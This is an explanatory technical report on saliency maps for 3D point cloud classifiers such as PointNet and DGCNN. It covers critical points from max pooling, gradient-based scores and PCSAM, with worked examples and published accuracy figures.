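# Critical points and gradient saliency in point cloud networks: what the maps show and where they mislead

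## What does a point cloud network compute, and what would a map of important points tell us?

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space, usually on the surface of an object. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds directly, and researchers also make them by sampling points from 3D computer models. A point cloud network is a neural network that takes a point cloud as input and returns a label for the object, such as "chair", "lamp" or "guitar".

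A saliency map scores every point by how much it mattered to the label, and the scores are usually shown as colours on the object. This report covers two families of maps. Critical points are the points that survive the network's max pooling step. Gradient scores measure how strongly the network's loss changes when a point moves. Such maps can help diagnose mistakes. *InfoCons* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to examine why a network confuses a plant with a flower pot, and names autonomous vehicles as a setting where people need to understand such errors.

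### The problem of order

In the simplest case, each point is three numbers, x, y and z. Bello, Yu and Wang (2020), in *Deep learning on 3D point clouds*, list three differences between point clouds and images: the points are denser in some regions than in others, they don't lie on a grid, and they have no order. A file stores the points in some order, but shuffling them doesn't change the object. A cloud of 1,024 points, the usual size in this field, has 1,024! possible orderings, a number with 2,640 digits, and the network should give the same answer for all of them.

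An ordinary network's output depends on the order of the points, because it applies one set of weights to the first entry of its input and another set to the second. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, measured how this affects accuracy on ModelNet40, a standard set of 40 object classes. A plain network that took the unsorted list as input reached 24.2% accuracy, and sorting the points first raised this to 45.0%. Sorting doesn't fully solve the problem, because any rule that puts the points of a 3D space in a list must place some close neighbours far apart, so a tiny shift in a point's position can move it a long way down the list. A recurrent network, which reads the points one after another, did better at 78.5%.

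### PointNet

Qi and colleagues' solution was to process every point separately with the same function and then combine the results with an operation that ignores order. The shared function, h, is a small network with layers of 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units. It turns a point's three coordinates into 1,024 numbers, or channels. Since h takes one point at a time, these numbers depend only on the point's position, so each channel is a fixed function over space. When Qi and colleagues plotted some of the channels over a cube around the object, each had high values in its own region, and the regions varied in shape and were scattered through the cube.

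Then comes max pooling. For each channel k the network keeps only the largest value found at any point:

uₖ = max( hₖ(x₁), hₖ(x₂), …, hₖ(xₙ) )

If a channel has the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 at three points, the pooled value is 0.9 regardless of the order of the points. The 1,024 pooled values form the global feature. A classifier head computes the label from the global feature alone, using two more layers of 512 and 256 units followed by an output layer that gives one score per class.

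A sum or an average would ignore order just as well. In the same experiment, though, average pooling reached 83.8%, an attention-weighted sum 83.0% and max pooling 87.1%. Qi and colleagues also proved that this design, with enough channels, can approximate any continuous function of a point set as closely as one likes. (In the worst case, the proof runs, the network can divide space into small cells and record which of them contain a point.)

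Using the maximum matters a great deal for saliency maps because, barring ties, a single point supplies the value of each channel and the other 1,023 contribute nothing to it. Bello and colleagues call this "winner-take-all". The points that supply the value of at least one channel are called critical points.

PointNet has optional alignment networks, called T-Nets, that complicate this picture. Qi and colleagues added them because turning a chair around changes every coordinate, and so every output of h, even though it is still a chair. The first T-Net is a miniature PointNet that computes a 3×3 matrix A from the whole cloud, and PointNet multiplies every point by A before going further. The second does the same partway through h, with a 64×64 matrix that acts on the points' features. A matrix of that size is hard to train, so the training loss includes the penalty ‖I − AAᵀ‖², where A is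 now the 64×64 matrix. The penalty is small when A is close to a rotation or reflection, which loses no information.

The T-Nets raised accuracy on ModelNet40 modestly, from 87.1% with neither to 89.2% with both and the penalty. The first alone gave 87.9%, and the second alone gave 86.9% without the penalty and 87.4% with it. For reading a map, the side effect matters more than the accuracy gain, because A depends on the whole cloud and moving one point can therefore change the features of all the others. A point's features depend strictly on its own position only when PointNet has no T-Nets.

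### DGCNN

Two points with the same coordinates get the same features from h, even if one lies in the middle of a flat table top and the other on the rim of a bowl. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, designed a network, DGCNN, that takes a point's surroundings into account. It first links each point to its k nearest neighbours, with k = 20 as the standard setting, and then applies an operation called EdgeConv. For point i, neighbour j and channel m, EdgeConv computes

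eᵢⱼₘ = ReLU( θₘ · (xⱼ − xᵢ) + φₘ · xᵢ )

and gives point i the largest of these values over its neighbours. ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and θₘ and φₘ are weights that the network learns. The first term contains the offset from the point to its neighbour, which describes local shape. The second contains the point's own position.

Suppose θₘ points straight up and φₘ is zero. On the flat seat of a chair, every offset is horizontal, so the channel is zero. Where the backrest begins to rise, some neighbour is higher than the point, so the channel is positive. PointNet's h does not receive such differences between points. Wang and colleagues show that PointNet is the special case of their design in which the graph has no edges between points.

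After the first EdgeConv layer, each point has 64 features instead of three coordinates. Before each later layer, DGCNN rebuilds the graph so that a point's neighbours are the points with the most similar features, wherever they lie on the object. In Wang and colleagues' figures, the legs of a table are close together in the last layer's feature space although they stand at opposite corners. The classification network has four EdgeConv layers, with 64, 64, 128 and 256 channels. It joins their outputs into 512 features per point, maps these to 1,024 channels with a shared layer, pools over all points and applies a head much like PointNet's. It has no T-Net.

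On ModelNet40, a version with a fixed graph reached 91.7% accuracy. Feeding in offsets instead of the neighbours' raw features raised it to 92.2%, and rebuilding the graph at each layer raised it to 92.9%. Accuracy also depended on the size of the neighbourhood, at 90.5% with five neighbours and 92.4% with forty. The drawback for the saliency maps is that a "point" at the final pooling step stands for a neighbourhood, which may be spread across the object after the graph has been rebuilt several times.

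### The test objects, and how old these networks are

ModelNet40 has 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 40 classes, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. They come from the ModelNet collection, which Wu, Song and colleagues assembled in *3D ShapeNets* (2014). Researchers usually sample 1,024 points evenly over the surface of each model and scale the result to fit a sphere of radius one. Some labels are doubtful. *ModelNet-R*, a newer edition, corrects labels and drops ambiguous and nearly flat objects. The small network in *SLNet* (2026) scores 94.53% on ModelNet-R and 93.64% on the original.

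*Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (Uy, Pham and colleagues, 2019) introduced ScanObjectNN, a harder dataset of 2,902 objects in 15 classes, taken from scans of real rooms and containing the holes and noise that scanning leaves. One variant contains only the object's points. A second keeps everything inside the object's bounding box, such as a piece of floor or wall. The hardest variant also shifts, rotates and rescales the box, so the cloud may lack part of the object and include more of its surroundings.

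| Test set | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 89.2% | 92.9% |
| ScanObjectNN, object only | 79.2% | 86.2% |
| ScanObjectNN, with background | 73.3% | 82.8% |
| ScanObjectNN, hardest variant | 68.2% | 78.1% |

The ModelNet40 figures come from Wang and colleagues; the others come from Uy and colleagues, who trained each network on the variant they tested it on. Networks trained on ModelNet40 did far worse on the scans. Even with the background removed and only the 11 classes shared by both datasets included, PointNet's accuracy was 42.3% and DGCNN's was 49.3%. Much of the evidence about saliency maps comes from ModelNet40, so it may not apply to scanned objects.

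Both networks are old by the standards of 2026, though their ModelNet40 scores barely show it. *Point-Focused Attention Meets Context-Scan State Space* (Qu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the best attention networks as stuck between 93.2% and 93.8% on ModelNet40, and reports 94.2% for its own network, PointLearner, 1.3 points above DGCNN's 2018 result. On the hardest variant of ScanObjectNN, PointLearner reaches 89.8%, nearly 12 points above DGCNN.

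The leading designs have also moved away from treating a point cloud as an unordered set. Point Transformer V3 arranges the points in a sequence instead, according to *3D sans 3D Scans* (2025). Large pretrained point cloud models, such as Sonata and Concerto, mostly build on that design, according to *DeFM* (2026). PointLearner averages its features before classification, so critical points have no direct counterpart at that step.

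PointNet and DGCNN are still in use. *MS-Point* (Yu and Xia, 2026) uses DGCNN as its default network, and pretraining with images raises the network's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 93.6%. *Fast Attention-Based Simplification of LiDAR Point Clouds for Object Detection and Classification* (2026) uses PointNet as its classifier. The transformer Point-BERT also contains a small PointNet, which turns patches of points into the units that the transformer processes (*A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation*, 2026).

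### Three meanings of "important"

F(S) denotes the score a network gives to the label of cloud S. "Point xᵢ is important" can mean at least three things.

- Sensitivity: F changes when xᵢ moves a little. The size of the derivative of F with respect to the point's coordinates measures this.
- Contribution: F changes when xᵢ disappears. The measure is F(S) minus F(S without xᵢ).
- Sufficiency: xᵢ belongs to a group of points that yields the same label without the rest of the cloud. This is a property of the group, and xᵢ has it only as a member.

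Sensitivity and contribution can pick out different points, even in a single channel of PointNet (without T-Nets). Suppose two points sit side by side at the tip of a wing, with channel values of 0.90 and 0.89, and the global feature rises if the first point moves outward. The first point is sensitive, but its contribution is close to nothing, because if it is deleted, the second point's value becomes the maximum and the channel drops by only 0.01. Now suppose a lone point lies in a region where the channel is flat at 0.90, while every other point has a value of 0.2 or less. Small moves change nothing, so its sensitivity is zero, but deleting it lowers the channel by at least 0.7.

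Scores computed by deleting one point at a time can also miss the importance of a group of points. A cup might have forty points on its handle. Deleting any one of them would hardly affect the network's output, but deleting all forty might change the label from cup to vase. Each point would then score nearly zero, even though the handle decides the label.

Sufficiency has the opposite weakness, since too many groups of points are sufficient. When Qi and colleagues deleted a random half of the points, PointNet's accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points. So for most objects a random half of the cloud is sufficient, and we learn almost nothing about a point from its membership in such a half. Sufficiency becomes informative only for small groups, but a classifier has to give some label to any input, however odd. When Li and colleagues placed all 1,024 points at the origin, PointNet labelled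 the result a guitar with 99.2% certainty. If the network keeps its label when only a handful of points remain, the label may reflect those points or whatever the network happens to output for clouds unlike any in its training data.

Li and colleagues observe that existing methods differ in how they define importance. Critical point methods define it as the strongest response at the pooling step, and gradient methods define it as sensitivity. People who look at the coloured object tend to read either map as showing which points contributed to the prediction ("the network called it a chair because of these points"). Experiments are needed to test whether that reading is right.

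### Why looking at the map is not enough

We can roughly check a photograph's saliency map by looking at it. If a network labels a picture "dog" and the map highlights the grass, something is wrong with either the map or the network. Li and colleagues point out that a point cloud usually has no boundary between object and background. In a ModelNet40 chair, all 1,024 points lie on the chair. Maps that highlight the legs, the backrest or the corners of the seat all look reasonable, so we can't rule any of them out just by looking.

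Faithfulness is the degree to which a map's ranking of the points matches their actual effect on the network's output. Checking it requires changing the cloud and running the network again.

The background in ScanObjectNN's scans does little to make the visual check reliable. Uy and colleagues note that surroundings can be a useful hint, since laptops often sit on desks, but can also mislead. On their hardest variant, PointNet reached 74.4% accuracy when trained and tested without the background points and 68.2% with them, so those points affect what the network computes. A faithful map of the PointNet trained with background may well have to highlight a patch of wall behind a chair, and a judge who wanted the colours to stay on the chair would wrongly mark it down.

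## Which points does PointNet's max pooling keep, and what does that prove?

PointNet's classifier head receives only the pooled values, so removing a point that supplies none of them doesn't change the output. Qi and colleagues formalized this as Theorem 2. The theorem is the best argument for treating critical points as an explanation, but it proves less than pictures of critical points suggest.

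### Theorem 2 and its proof

Write S for a cloud, h for the shared function that turns a point into K channel values, u(S) for the vector of pooled values and γ for the classifier head. The output is then f(S) = γ(u(S)). This describes PointNet without T-Nets. The theorem has two parts:

- Every cloud S has a critical set C and an upper-bound shape N such that f(T) = f(S) for any cloud T that contains all of C and lies inside N.
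- C has at most K points.

The proof is short.

1. For each channel k, pick one point of S at which hₖ reaches its largest value, uₖ. These points form C. There is one pick per channel, so C has at most K points, and fewer if the same point supplies several channels.
2. Let N be the set of all positions p in space with hₖ(p) ≤ uₖ in every channel, whether or not S has a point there.
3. Take any cloud T that contains C and lies inside N. In channel k, T includes the point picked in step 1, so its maximum is at least uₖ. No point of T exceeds uₖ, because all of them lie in N. The maximum is therefore exactly uₖ.
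4. The same holds in every channel, so u(T) = u(S). The head receives the same input for both clouds and returns the same output.

"Output" here means every class score. The critical set alone gives the head exactly the same input as the full cloud, so all the scores match exactly, and the usual doubt about a label that survives on only a handful of points doesn't apply. This proves, without an experiment, that the critical set is sufficient for the prediction.

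The proof doesn't depend on training, so a PointNet with random weights also has a critical set for every input shape. The theorem therefore can't show that critical points are related to the features that distinguish a chair from other objects. It also doesn't show that they are necessary for the prediction.

### Five points, worked through

A two-dimensional example with five points and three channels illustrates both the theorem and its limits. The head computes one class score, 3u₁ + 0u₂ + u₃.

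| Point | max(x, 0) | max(y, 0) | max(−y, 0) | Critical? | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 3.5 |
| B (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | no | 3.8 |
| C (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | 3.8 |
| D (0.2, −0.8) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | yes | 3.0 |
| E (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | no | 3.8 |

The pooled values are 1, 1 and 0.8, so the score is 3 + 0 + 0.8 = 3.8. The critical points are A, C and D, and a cloud of only those three points also scores 3.8.

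The upper-bound shape contains every position with x no larger than 1 and y between −0.8 and 1. It covers nine tenths of a square of side 2 centered on the origin. We could add a thousand points in this region, including one at the corner (1, 1), without changing the score. B and E could also move anywhere within it without changing the score.

Removing A alone lowers the score by 0.3, because B's value of 0.9 becomes the maximum in the first channel. Removing D alone lowers it by 0.8, because no other point has a positive value in the third channel. Removing C alone changes nothing, even though C supplies the maximum of the second channel, because the head multiplies that channel by zero. Removing B alone also changes nothing, but removing A and B together lowers the score by 2.4, because the maximum in the first channel then drops to D's value of 0.2.

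So the critical set includes C, which doesn't affect this score, and leaves out B, which affects it a lot once its neighbour is removed.

### How many points are critical?

Finding the critical set takes almost no extra computation, because max pooling already finds the largest value in each channel and the network only has to record which point supplied it. Nezhadarya, Taghavi and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Down-Sampling for Point Cloud Classification*, built this into a layer that reduces the number of points inside a network. The layer takes a table with one row per point and one column per channel, records which row holds the maximum in each column, and removes repeats from the resulting list. *Local-Area-Learning Network* (2020) uses the same procedure to choose the centres of the neighbourhoods that its network processes.

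The upper-bound shape takes more computation, because it includes positions where the object has no points. Qi and colleagues applied h to the points of a cube with edges of length 2, large enough to hold the unit sphere. They kept each position where no channel's value exceeded the pooled value for that channel.

The theorem limits C to at most K points, but the standard PointNet has 1,024 channels and takes 1,024 points, so the limit allows every point to be critical. Dovrat, Lang and Avidan (2018) measured the size of the critical set in *Learning to Sample*. Over the ModelNet40 test set, a PointNet without T-Nets had 429 critical points per cloud on average, or 42% of the points, so a map of critical points is not very selective. Each critical point supplies the maximum for about 2.4 channels on average.

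The number of critical points depends on the network. A PointNet with only 64 pooled channels can have at most 64 critical points, and Qi and colleagues found that widening the pooling layer from 64 to 1,024 channels raised accuracy by only 2 to 4 percentage points. In *Synthetic LiDAR Data Generation and Deterministic Downsampling for Point Cloud Classification*, Meyer and Reitmann (2026) placed a pretrained version of Nezhadarya and colleagues' downsampling layer in front of a classifier on a Raspberry Pi. The layer reduced clouds of 1,024 points to between 40 and 60 distinct points, and the classifier's accuracy was 88.36%. A count like this describes a particular trained layer, so we shouldn't read it as the number of points needed to classify an object.

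### Is the critical set a skeleton?

Qi and colleagues plotted critical sets for a few objects and said they showed the "skeleton" of each shape. They used the word loosely, since a geometric skeleton runs through the middle of an object, while critical points are selected from the cloud and so lie on the object's surface. Their evidence is a set of pictures. They did not measure how skeleton-like the points were or compare them with, for example, a random 42% of the cloud.

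Other papers describe similar pictures a little differently. *Local-Area-Learning Network* reports that its critical points tend to lie in characteristic areas and rarely on flat ones. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, agree that critical points mark prominent regions, but find the choice of points elsewhere on the object "nearly random".

The critical set also depends on how the network was trained. *Self-Supervised Learning with Multi-View Rendering for 3D Point Cloud Analysis* (2022) compares the critical sets of networks with different pretraining on the same objects. After Jigsaw pretraining, the critical points were sometimes sparse, and after OcCo pretraining, they tended to be missing along thin parts. The critical set is therefore not simply the object's skeleton, which wouldn't change with the pretraining.

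The upper-bound shape shows even more clearly that the same caution is needed, because some of its features come from the network rather than the object. Qi and colleagues computed it for objects that their network had never seen in training, such as a teapot and a rabbit. The shapes contained more flat surfaces than they should have, which they attributed to training data that consisted mostly of man-made objects with many flat sides.

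### Does the theorem explain PointNet's robustness?

Qi and colleagues use Theorem 2 to explain why PointNet loses only 3.8 percentage points of accuracy when a random half of the cloud is missing. The loss was 2.4 points when they chose the remaining half by farthest point sampling, which spreads the sample evenly by repeatedly picking the point farthest from those already chosen. They measured this on the plain max-pooling network without T-Nets, so the theorem applies. In the same comparison, VoxNet, which first sorts the points into a 32 × 32 × 32 grid of cells, fell from 86.3% to 46.0% accuracy when half the points were missing.

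I don't think the theorem alone can explain this result. It guarantees an unchanged output only if every critical point is kept. A random half of the cloud keeps about half of the 429 critical points and has practically no chance of keeping them all. So the pooled values must have changed for nearly every object in this experiment, yet the label usually stayed the same. Qi and colleagues also appeal to the continuity of h, which is more useful here. Points close together have similar channel values, so deleting a critical point usually leaves a neighbour with nearly the same value, as deleting A leaves B.

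The theorem covers added points only if they fall inside the upper-bound shape. When Qi and colleagues scattered stray points through the unit sphere, accuracy stayed above 80% with strays making up a fifth of the cloud, but only for networks trained with such points.

### Counting the channels

Membership in the critical set is yes or no. Nezhadarya and colleagues point out that a point supplying two channels and a point supplying ten get the same treatment. Their weighted version of the layer lists a point once for every channel it supplies, which makes it more likely to survive the shrinking step. (Li and colleagues describe another way of turning the yes-or-no set into a graded score, Critical Points++, which relies on mean pooling.)

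Dovrat and colleagues tested how well the channel counts rank points. For each object, they kept only the points that supplied the most channels and fed these to a PointNet trained on full clouds. They compared the result with farthest point sampling, which uses no information from the network.

| Points kept | Most channels supplied | Farthest point sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
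| 512 | 87.3% | 85.6% |
| 256 | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| 128 | 76.0% | 68.1% |
| 64 | 45.6% | 49.4% |
| 32 | 22.5% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 16.3% |

Theorem 2 leads us to expect the perfect result at 512 points. The average critical set has 429 points, so the top 512 usually contain all of it and the pooled values stay the same. At 256 points the ranking must leave out many critical points but still does well. At 64 points and below it does worse than an even spread of points chosen without using the network.

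A likely reason is that the count treats each point separately. The points with the highest counts may crowd into a few regions and leave the channels that respond elsewhere without a good value, whereas an evenly spread set has points near every part of the object. If so, the top-ranked points, which are the ones people look at, are the least reliable part of the ranking when taken as a group.

In the five-point example, A, C and D each supply one channel, so counting channels doesn't distinguish D, whose removal causes a drop of 0.8, from C, whose removal causes none. Nezhadarya and colleagues sort points by the sum of the pooled values each one supplies, which works slightly worse here. A and C score 1 and D scores 0.8, so the point whose removal causes the largest drop comes last.

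### Ties

The proof picks one point per channel. If several points share the maximum, any of them will do for the proof, but the choice matters for a map. PointNet's channels end in a ReLU, so a channel can be zero at every point of a cloud, which makes all the points tie.

Suppose we add a fourth channel, max(−x, 0), to the example. None of the five points has a negative x, so the channel is zero for all of them. Software that looks for the position of the maximum will still return some point, commonly the first in the file. If that point is E, then E becomes critical. Reordering the file can then make a different point critical, even though it doesn't change the network's output.

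Levi and Gilboa's definition avoids the problem by calling a point critical only if its value in some channel is strictly larger than that of every other point. A channel that is zero everywhere therefore contributes no critical point. Its pooled value doesn't change as a result, because any point that remains will keep the channel at zero. The upper-bound shape still depends on the fourth channel, though. A new point at (−0.5, 0) would raise that channel above zero, so the channel restricts the shape to positions where x is between 0 and 1.

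The strict definition can also fail when points tie for a maximum above zero. If the cloud contains a second copy of A, neither copy is strictly larger than the other in the first channel, so neither counts as critical, and the critical set shrinks to C and D. A cloud of only those two scores 1.4 instead of 3.8, so the theorem no longer holds for this set. Exact copies occur in practice. When Qi and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into clouds of 256 points, they filled any cloud that had too few points with copies of one of its points. A safer rule is to pick one point from each tie and skip the channels whose maximum is zero.

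### Substitutes

Point B shows the weakness of critical-point maps. It supplies the maximum in no channel, so the map leaves it uncoloured, just like E. Yet in the most heavily weighted channel, B's value is 90% of A's, while E's is 10%. Levi and Gilboa distinguish between a point's actual contribution to the pooled values and its potential to contribute. B contributes nothing but has a lot of potential, which the critical set does not record.

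Real clouds contain many points like B, because when one object has 1,024 points, most have close neighbours. When Dovrat and colleagues removed each object's entire critical set, PointNet's accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%, and they concluded that the set is "not that critical".

Dovrat and colleagues also trained a network, S-NET, to pick small samples of points that PointNet would classify correctly. Its samples covered no more of the critical set than random samples did, and the pooled values computed from them were about as far from the original ones as those computed from random samples. If PointNet's decisions depended on the critical points, S-NET should have learned to find them. Dovrat and colleagues explain the result by redundancy. PointNet chooses between 40 classes using a global feature of 1,024 numbers, so many different global features lead to the same label, and many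 different groups of points can produce a feature that leads to that label.

The critical set consists of the points that fix PointNet's global feature exactly, but a far less precise feature is enough to produce the same label.

### The T-Nets have critical points of their own

The analysis so far leaves out the T-Nets, whose matrices depend on the whole cloud. Each T-Net has its own max pooling over 1,024 channels, so the full network has three max poolings. A map of critical points usually shows only the points kept by the last one.

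A point that supplies nothing to the last pooling may still supply a maximum inside a T-Net. Removing it then changes the T-Net's matrix, and with it the features of every other point. Suppose the five-point example has a T-Net with the single channel max(1 − |x| − |y|, 0), which is 0.8 at E and zero at the other four points. Suppose also that the T-Net multiplies all coordinates by 0.2 plus the pooled value. With E present, the factor is 1 and the earlier results don't change. Without E, the factor is 0.2, so the whole cloud shrinks to a fifth of its size and the score falls from 3.8 to 0.76. Removing E lowers the score far more than removing any other single point, even though E isn't in the critical set of the last pooling.

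I built this extreme case as an illustration, and a trained T-Net may not react so strongly. In any case, we can fix the problem by keeping the critical points of all three poolings. If we delete only other points, the first T-Net's matrix stays the same. The second T-Net then receives the same features for the remaining points, so its matrix stays the same too, and so does the result of the last pooling. The limit on the number of critical points rises to 3 × 1,024, which is still no restriction for a cloud of 1,024 points.

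### What do the channels respond to?

The critical set is the same for every class because the network computes it before the classification head. In the example, C is irrelevant to the one score we looked at, but it would matter to a class that depended mainly on the second channel. A map of a chair's critical points therefore covers the evidence for all 40 classes, including "chair" and "sofa".

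We could try to account for the head by multiplying each pooled value by its weight. A then gets 3, D gets 0.8 and C gets 0. This is right for C, but it puts A far ahead of D, although removing D lowers the score more. PointNet's real head also has two hidden layers, so a channel has no fixed weight, and its effect on a class score depends on the values of the other channels.

The regions in Qi and colleagues' plots of the channels are hard to connect with parts of an object, so in *Explaining the PointNet* (2019), Zhang, Huang and colleagues took a given cloud and coloured the points whose value in one channel exceeded a threshold. On an aeroplane, some channels responded to the wing, others to the head or the tail. The regions overlapped heavily, which is unsurprising given that there are 1,024 channels and an aeroplane has only a few parts.

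Zhang and colleagues think the overlap between channels helps because one channel can pick up a part that another misses. They also think it makes the network harder to interpret, and it does make critical points harder to interpret. Several points on a wing may each be critical because they supply different channels that all respond to the wing.

Some evidence suggests that a channel responds to the same part on different objects. Qi and colleagues paired the critical points that supplied the same channel on two chairs, and did the same with two tables. They present the pairs as matching places on the two objects. They show 20 randomly chosen pairs for the chairs and 20 for the tables, but report no error rate.

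Zhang and colleagues also ask how much each channel counts for a class, but they report no weights for individual channels. The closest thing to an answer is in a physics paper. *An equation-of-state-meter for CBM using PointNet* (2021) trains a PointNet with 512 pooled channels to distinguish two kinds of collision event. For each of 10,000 pairs of events, one of each kind, it finds the channel whose pooled values differ most. This was channel 104 in about 24% of the pairs and channel 410 in about 14%. Channel 104 turned out to estimate the total number of particle tracks, which is much easier to understand than a cloud of coloured dots. But a large difference between classes doesn't prove that the head uses the channel. In the five-point example, the second channel could differ enormously between two clouds without affecting the class score.

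To examine the classification decision itself, Zhang and colleagues built a different network, C-PointNet. It keeps PointNet's per-point layers, then reduces each point's features to one value per class and averages these values over the cloud. The map colours each point by its highest-value class. In correctly classified objects, this was the right class for most points, while in misclassified objects the points were often split among several classes. Easily confused objects, such as a vase and a flower pot, had similar maps.

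C-PointNet reached 88.0% on ModelNet40, 0.7 percentage points below the PointNet that Zhang and colleagues retrained for comparison, and they treat its maps as showing how PointNet classifies shapes. I think that goes too far, because similar accuracy doesn't mean that the two networks rely on the same points. C-PointNet uses averaging, so every point contributes to the result. It therefore has no critical points, and B would count for nearly as much as A.

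## How does a gradient become a score for each point?

Maps of critical points leave out the classifier head, so Li and colleagues consider them insufficient to fully explain a decision. A gradient includes the head because it measures how the final class score, or the loss, changes when a point moves.

### The plain gradient

For a point with coordinates x, y and z, the gradient of the class score F is a vector of three derivatives:

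g = (∂F/∂x, ∂F/∂y, ∂F/∂z)

The gradient g points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and its length is the rise per unit of distance in that direction. If g is (2, 0, 0), moving the point by 0.01 along the x axis raises the score by about 0.02. Backpropagation, the procedure used to find derivatives during training, computes the gradients of all 1,024 points in one backward pass. Levi and Gilboa found that this took 6 milliseconds on PointNet, while finding the critical points took 0.008 milliseconds.

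Some methods use the gradient of the loss instead of the class score. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true label. Its derivative with respect to the true class's score is p − 1, which is only −0.01 when p is 0.99. Objects that the network classifies correctly and confidently therefore tend to have tiny loss gradients, so comparing gradient sizes between objects is not very informative. The loss also depends on the scores of the other classes. For a chair, a point can reduce the loss by lowering the "sofa" score as well as by raising the "chair" score.

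In the five-point example, where the score is 3u₁ + 0u₂ + u₃, the gradient is (3, 0) at A and (0, −1) at D. Moving A to the right raises the score by 3 per unit of distance, and moving D down raises it by 1. The gradients at B, C and E are zero.

A map needs one number per point, but the gradient at each point has two or three. An obvious choice is the gradient's length, which gives A a score of 3 and D a score of 1. Rotating the axes doesn't change the length, but the length has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a point supports the label or counts against it.

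Adding up the derivatives gives a score that can be positive or negative, but it depends on the choice of axes. A's derivatives add up to 3. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the derivatives become either 2.12 and 2.12, which add up to 4.24, or 2.12 and −2.12, which add up to zero, depending on the direction of the turn. In *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*, Tan and Kotthaus (2021) use a related method that fits a simple linear model around each object and adds the values for the three axes. They note that other ways of combining the three values would change the explanation and deserve study.

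### Why max pooling leaves many points with a gradient of zero

Levi and Gilboa use the chain rule to follow the gradient backwards through the network. Write uₖ for the pooled value of channel k. The gradient at point xᵢ is then

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂F/∂uₖ) · (∂uₖ/∂xᵢ)

The first factor describes the head, and the second describes everything up to the pooling step. The pooled value uₖ is the value of hₖ at the winning point, so a small change at any other point has no effect on it. If each point's features depend only on its own position, ∂uₖ/∂xᵢ is zero unless xᵢ is the winner in channel k. Only the channels that xᵢ wins contribute to the sum, so a point that wins none has a gradient of exactly zero.

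Levi and Gilboa's Proposition 1 turns this into a count. For a cloud of N points and a network with K pooled channels, at least N − K points have zero gradients, because K channels can have at most K different winners. The proposition has two conditions:

- The network doesn't mix information between points before pooling.
- The cloud has more points than the network has channels.

The standard PointNet has 1,024 points and 1,024 pooled features, so it does not meet the proposition's condition on numbers, and the proposition does not guarantee any zero gradients. In practice, trained networks still have many. Dovrat and colleagues found an average of 429 critical points per cloud in a PointNet without T-Nets, which leaves an average of 595 points with a zero gradient. Levi and Gilboa show an aeroplane on which the gradients at the base of the wing are zero.

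The guarantee covers a larger share of the points in denser clouds. The raw clouds in 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned into 3D shapes, have about 20,000 points each. If we fed one to a PointNet without T-Nets, at least about 18,900 of its points would have zero gradients, whatever the network had learned.

T-Nets break the no-mixing condition because the gradient can also reach a point through a T-Net's matrix. A point is sure to have a zero gradient only if it supplies no value to the output of any of the three pooling steps.

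A critical point can also have a zero gradient, as C does, because the head's output does not depend on the channel C supplies. The gradient is also zero when small movements of the point do not change, to first order, any of the channels it supplies. The plain gradient therefore highlights a subset of the critical points and, like the critical set, leaves out B.

It also changes abruptly. If B moves right by a little more than 0.1, it overtakes A, and the entire gradient of 3 jumps from A to B, even though the class score changes smoothly.

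### PCSAM: from deleting a point to moving it

The gradient measures sensitivity, while most readers of a map want to know about contribution. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Saliency Maps for Adversarial Point-Cloud Generation*, tried to get from one to the other. They define a point's contribution as the rise in the loss when the point is deleted:

L(S without xᵢ) − L(S)

Computing this exactly would take one run of the network per point, and checking every possible group of points is infeasible. A gradient can't replace those runs directly, because a point can't be partly deleted. Their method, PCSAM, works around this in four steps.

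The first is to move a point to the centre of the cloud instead of deleting it. Zheng and colleagues reason that the outer points carry the shape of the object and that a point at the centre has almost no effect on the label. They define the centre by the median of the x, y and z coordinates separately, because stray points affect medians less than averages. In the published version, *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, they add that the centre is in the same place for every object once the clouds have been aligned, so a point there can't help distinguish the classes.

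That argument shows that a central point carries no information about the class, but not that it has no effect on the output. In a PointNet without T-Nets, moving a point to the centre is the same as deleting it only if, in every channel, at least one remaining point has a value as high as the centre's. Otherwise the move raises a pooled value, which deletion can't do.

Zheng and colleagues tested the substitution on thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 of the 1,024 points from one cloud in each pair and moving the same points to the centre in the other. They picked the 100 points at random, by distance or by PCSAM score, and in each case PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of pairs. The test is easier to pass than it may seem because 100 points in the same place count as one under max pooling, so the two clouds effectively differ by only one extra point at the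 centre. The test also compares labels, while the score is supposed to estimate changes in the loss.

*XAI for Point Cloud Data using Perturbations based on Meaningful Segmentation* (2025) still uses this substitution. It "removes" a part, such as the bonnet of a car, by shifting all its points to one chosen point, then measures the change in the class score directly, without a gradient. Tan and Kotthaus object that such substitutions can leave a heap of overlapping points, so it is unclear whether the output changed because the part was gone or because the heap was there. They delete the points instead, which a point cloud network allows because max pooling accepts any number of points.

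PCSAM's second step is to keep only the part of the gradient that points towards or away from the centre. Write c for the centre and r for the distance from c to the point x. The derivative of the loss with respect to r is

∂L/∂r = ∇L · (x − c) / r

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the point. A small move of length δ towards the centre changes the loss by about −(∂L/∂r)δ, so a positive value of −∂L/∂r means that moving the point inward makes the prediction worse. The sideways part of the gradient drops out, and a point that the network reacts to only when it slides sideways gets a score of zero.

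Zheng and colleagues chose distances and angles over x, y and z because x, y and z depend on the viewpoint. Their centre still depends on it somewhat, because it is a median taken separately along each axis. Rotating the five-point example by 45 degrees moves its centre from (0.2, 0.1) to the position of B, though the effect is this extreme largely because there are only five points.

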